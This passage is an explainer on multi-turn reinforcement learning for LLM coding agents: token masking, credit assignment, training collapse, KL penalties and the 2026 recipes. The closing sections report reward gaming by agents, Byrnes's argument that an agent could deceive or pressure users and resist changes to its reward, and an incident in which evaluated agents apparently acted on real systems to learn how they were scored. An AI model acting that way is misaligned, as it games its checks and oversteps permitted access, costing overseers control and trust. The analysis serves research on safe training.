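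Hidden state also makes it harder to restart a rollout partway through. A single-turn model can restart from its text alone, but an agent also needs its files and programs restored to the same state. Cursor built a system that can copy a running environment, including its memory, in the middle of a rollout. Coding agents would need something similar to use VinePPO's sampled continuations.

### Keeping the environment's text out of the loss

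A multi-turn rollout is one long text in which the model's tokens alternate with tokens from its tools. If $h_t$ is the history before action $a_t$, the rollout's probability is

$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Only the $\pi_\theta$ factors contain the model's weights, so the observation terms drop out of the gradient, as the terms for CartPole's physics did in the first section.

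Developers have to make sure of this, because a language model assigns a probability to any token, including those a tool wrote. If the training code treated the whole text as the model's response, a successful rollout would also make the model more likely to write "all tests pass" itself. Developers prevent this by masking the tool's tokens, which means giving them zero weight in the loss. The model still reads them, and they still influence its next action. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open model trained for coding and other agentic work, describes this kind of masking. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers also keep the mistakes in the example trajectories but mask them, so that the model learns to recover from an error without learning to make it.

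The environment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If the machine running the tests crashed, a correct solution would earn 0. GLM-5's developers record why each rollout failed and exclude those that crashed. If more than half of a group remains, they fill the gaps with copies of valid rollouts. Otherwise, they discard the group. In a group of eight, they would copy three of the five valid rollouts after three crashes, but discard the whole group after four.

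### Long rollouts and outdated policies

One rollout may fix a bug in six turns while another takes a hundred. If training waits for the slowest rollout in every batch, much of the hardware sits idle. GLM-5 and Composer 2 therefore use asynchronous training, in which some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights. But the policy may change several times during a long rollout, so different versions of the model may write different parts of it.

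PPO's probability ratio corrects for outdated samples, but storing every old version of a large model to calculate it would be impractical. GLM-5's developers instead save each token's probability when the model generates it. They also ignore any token whose ratio is too far from 1 in either direction, which is stricter than PPO's clipping. Suppose a token in a failed rollout is now five times as likely as when the model generated it. PPO would multiply its negative advantage by five, while GLM-5's rule would ignore the token.

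The developers also discard rollouts whose oldest part comes from a policy too many versions old. This improves stability but probably removes long rollouts more often than short ones, which may be a problem when training the model for long tasks. Cursor reduces the need for such filtering by updating the model's weights during a rollout, so later tokens come from a more recent policy.

### Dividing the credit among turns

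When the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives the same credit to every token in all six turns of the coding task, including the tokens in the faulty edit. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. An episode of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, can have 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*).

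Their algorithm, GiGPO, uses the fact that agents often return to the same situation. It runs several rollouts of one task from the same starting state and computes GRPO's usual advantage for each complete rollout. It then finds every state that occurs more than once, in the same rollout or in different ones, and compares the actions taken there. Each action's return is discounted by turn, and its step advantage is

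$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(\text{returns of all actions from the same state})}{F},$$

where $F$ is either their standard deviation or simply 1. The total advantage is the sum of the two advantages.

The paper illustrates this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one rollout, the model clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it moves on to the next page and never finds the item. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per turn and the purchase earns a reward of 1. The wrong click, the right click and the move to the next page have returns of 0.73, 0.90 and 0. With $F = 1$, their step advantages are 0.19, 0.36 and −0.54. GRPO would give both clicks the same credit. GiGPO gives the right click more, although the wrong click still gets some positive credit because the model recovered from it.

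Discounting by turn reduces a delayed reward much less than discounting by token. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a reward keeps 61% of its value over a 50-turn episode, however many tokens the turns contain.

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with eight rollouts per task. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with $F = 1$ for GiGPO:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
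|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 75.5 | 52.1 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points and needed no extra rollouts. Its additional calculations added 0.54 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 363 seconds, an increase of 0.15%. (The GiGPO paper reports less than 0.002%, probably because it printed the fraction 0.0015 as a percentage.) *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the ALFWorld comparison with the smaller model. GRPO reached 75.8% and GiGPO 85.5%, a somewhat smaller advantage than in the original comparison. The 2026 paper's own method reached 90.1%.

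GiGPO depends on finding identical states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups it formed contained at least two actions. In a large software project, two rollouts may never produce exactly the same files. If no states match, GiGPO gives the same updates as GRPO.

Matching observations instead of states makes groups easier to find. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups steps by the exact text the environment returned, such as a web page or a Python error. But different states can return the same text. In the coding task, turns 2 and 4 both return "File saved", yet the function still has a bug after turn 2. Comparing the actions that follow these two turns would credit the model for differences in the code rather than in its choices.

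*GAGPO* (2026) changes only how GiGPO assigns credit and reports smoother updates and less variable advantages. It also reports that entropy falls faster, which it interprets as a sign of stability. The faster fall could also mean that the model is losing variety, given the entropy collapse seen in single-turn RLVR. Like the other papers on assigning credit by turn, it uses ALFWorld and WebShop, so we know less about how these methods perform on real software.

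### When multi-turn training collapses

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how such training fails. It used small Qwen2.5 models and four tasks: a choice between two uncertain options (Bandit), Sokoban, WebShop, and Frozen Lake, in which the player may slip and move in an unintended direction. Each batch had 8 starting situations, with 16 rollouts of up to five turns for each situation.

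With PPO and GRPO, performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved early and later collapsed. The models' reasoning was varied at first but turned into repeated phrases, which the researchers call an "Echo Trap". The rewards within a group often became more uniform before performance fell. With PPO on Frozen Lake, their standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward collapsed only at step 90. Sudden jumps in gradient size came later, and the model usually did not recover from them.

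With PPO on Frozen Lake, training only on the 75% of starting situations with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140. Keeping only the top 50% prevented it during the experiment.

The results in *RAGEN* don't clearly support its view of the collapse as a problem of multi-turn training. The collapse also occurred in Bandit, which has only one turn, but not in WebShop, which has several. The researchers suggest that WebShop was easier because the model could already do it fairly well. Pretraining may therefore matter as much as the number of turns. Most of the models were also small, with only 0.5 billion parameters.

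A follow-up found a failure that entropy doesn't reveal. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents that keep varying their wording but write the same kind of reasoning for every task. For a prompt $X$ and reasoning $Z$, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Researchers usually monitor $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety among responses to the same prompt. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. An agent that starts every coding task by promising, in different words each time, to check the files carefully could score high on the first measure and near zero on the second.

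To estimate the mutual information, the researchers calculate which of 64 prompts makes a piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning has become a template, this identifies the right prompt only about once in 64 tries. Their best measure of this kind had a 0.39 correlation with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

They attribute the problem to groups of responses with nearly equal rewards. The task reward provides almost no gradient for these groups, but a KL penalty or an entropy bonus still changes the weights in much the same way for every prompt. Over time, this can erase the differences between the model's responses to different tasks. Removing such groups improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

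### Are KL penalties coming back?

This finding complicates Lambert's claim that the KL penalty is "creeping back" in long agentic training because it provides stability. His example is Composer 2.

Cursor does use a KL term, but it describes a different main strategy for stability, which is to keep the rollouts as close as possible to the current policy. Its discussion of the KL term is mostly about how to measure the divergence. For a token sampled from the trained policy $q$, let $r = p/q$ be its probability under the comparison policy $p$ divided by its probability under $q$. Two common estimates are

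$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the same average because the difference between them, $r - 1$, averages to zero over samples from $q$. But if $p$ gives a token 100 times the probability that $q$ does, $k_1$ is −4.6 and $k_3$ is 94.4. Once the policies have diverged, a few such tokens can dominate the $k_3$ average for a batch, so Cursor uses $k_1$.

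Other developers do without the penalty. *GLM-5* reports removing it from reasoning RL to speed up improvement, and its stated objectives for agentic training don't include it either. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model over several turns to write fast code for graphics processors, added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 after the model began to produce nonsense. The reward then stopped rising, and strictly limiting the size of each update worked better. By contrast, *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, from October 2026, uses a coefficient of 0.01, ten times as large as the one in *Kevin*.

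Lambert is right that some agentic recipes include a KL term, but Composer 2 is weak evidence that the term keeps training stable. Limiting outdated rollouts, uninformative groups and very large updates addresses the causes of instability more directly.

### Two recipes from 2026

The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 coding environments from real bug reports and their fixes, covering thousands of projects in nine programming languages. Each environment has two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test failed before the original fix and passes after it, while a pass-to-pass test already passed before the fix and must keep passing. In the coding task above, the tests for $n = 10$ and $n = 20$ are fail-to-pass, and the test for $n = 2$ is pass-to-pass. The edit at turn 2 passes both fail-to-pass tests, so it would have earned the full reward without the pass-to-pass test.

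For web searches, they removed questions that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. They also had an agent check the remaining answers and rejected questions with more than one correct answer.

GLM-5's agentic training comes after supervised fine-tuning and RL on reasoning, and before RL on general tasks. Each stage can damage skills learned in earlier ones, so the developers finish with on-policy distillation. The teachers are models from the earlier stages, whereas Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use specialists in different fields.

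Composer 2 has a narrower purpose. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining mainly on code, and then used RL on tasks that resemble its users' requests. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, though the gain includes the effect of the additional pretraining.

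During Cursor's RL training, both the average score and the best score among several attempts improved on held-out tasks. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models became more reliable without solving more problems. Cursor may have benefited from avoiding repeated prompts, which Yuan and colleagues blame for the loss of variety. But Cursor didn't test this explanation, and its model is far larger.

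The reward in this recipe goes well beyond passing tests. It covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with extra rewards for style and communication. It also includes a penalty for effort $x$, which combines quantities such as tokens, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. This strongly encourages the model to finish easy tasks quickly but still allows it to work for a long time on hard ones.

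Cursor dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it magnifies small differences like these. Suppose eight rollouts all solve the task, and seven score 1.00 while a slightly longer one scores 0.99. GRPO would give the longer one an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give a single failure alongside seven successes.

Cursor still had to watch for unwanted behaviour. At one point, the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at another it used almost nothing but the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally adds new rewards in response to such behaviour.

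### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data will not take AI far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In RLHF, a person usually judges an answer without seeing what happens when someone follows it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a fitness coach. A person can also provide a grounded reward, for example by judging a cake recipe after eating the cake rather than after only reading the recipe.

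In the proposed scheme, users state a goal and give feedback, and the system learns which measurements to reward. The reward isn't tied to one fixed measurement, so if the chosen measurements lead to bad results, the users' dissatisfaction should change it.

Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved. A capable agent could obtain good measurements and positive feedback by deceiving or pressuring users, and it would have a reason to stop them from changing its reward. The coding task shows a mild form of this problem. Its test results are grounded because the code really ran, but without the third test, a faulty fix would have earned the reward. Composer 2's comments full of reasoning support one of Silver and Sutton's points, that people need to be able to revise the reward during training.

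An agent with tools can affect other computers when it makes a mistake or exploits the verifier, whereas a model in single-turn training only produces text. Cursor therefore sends all internet traffic from its training environments through a service that restricts it. In August 2026, METR reported on the previous month's Hugging Face incident, in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted on real systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.
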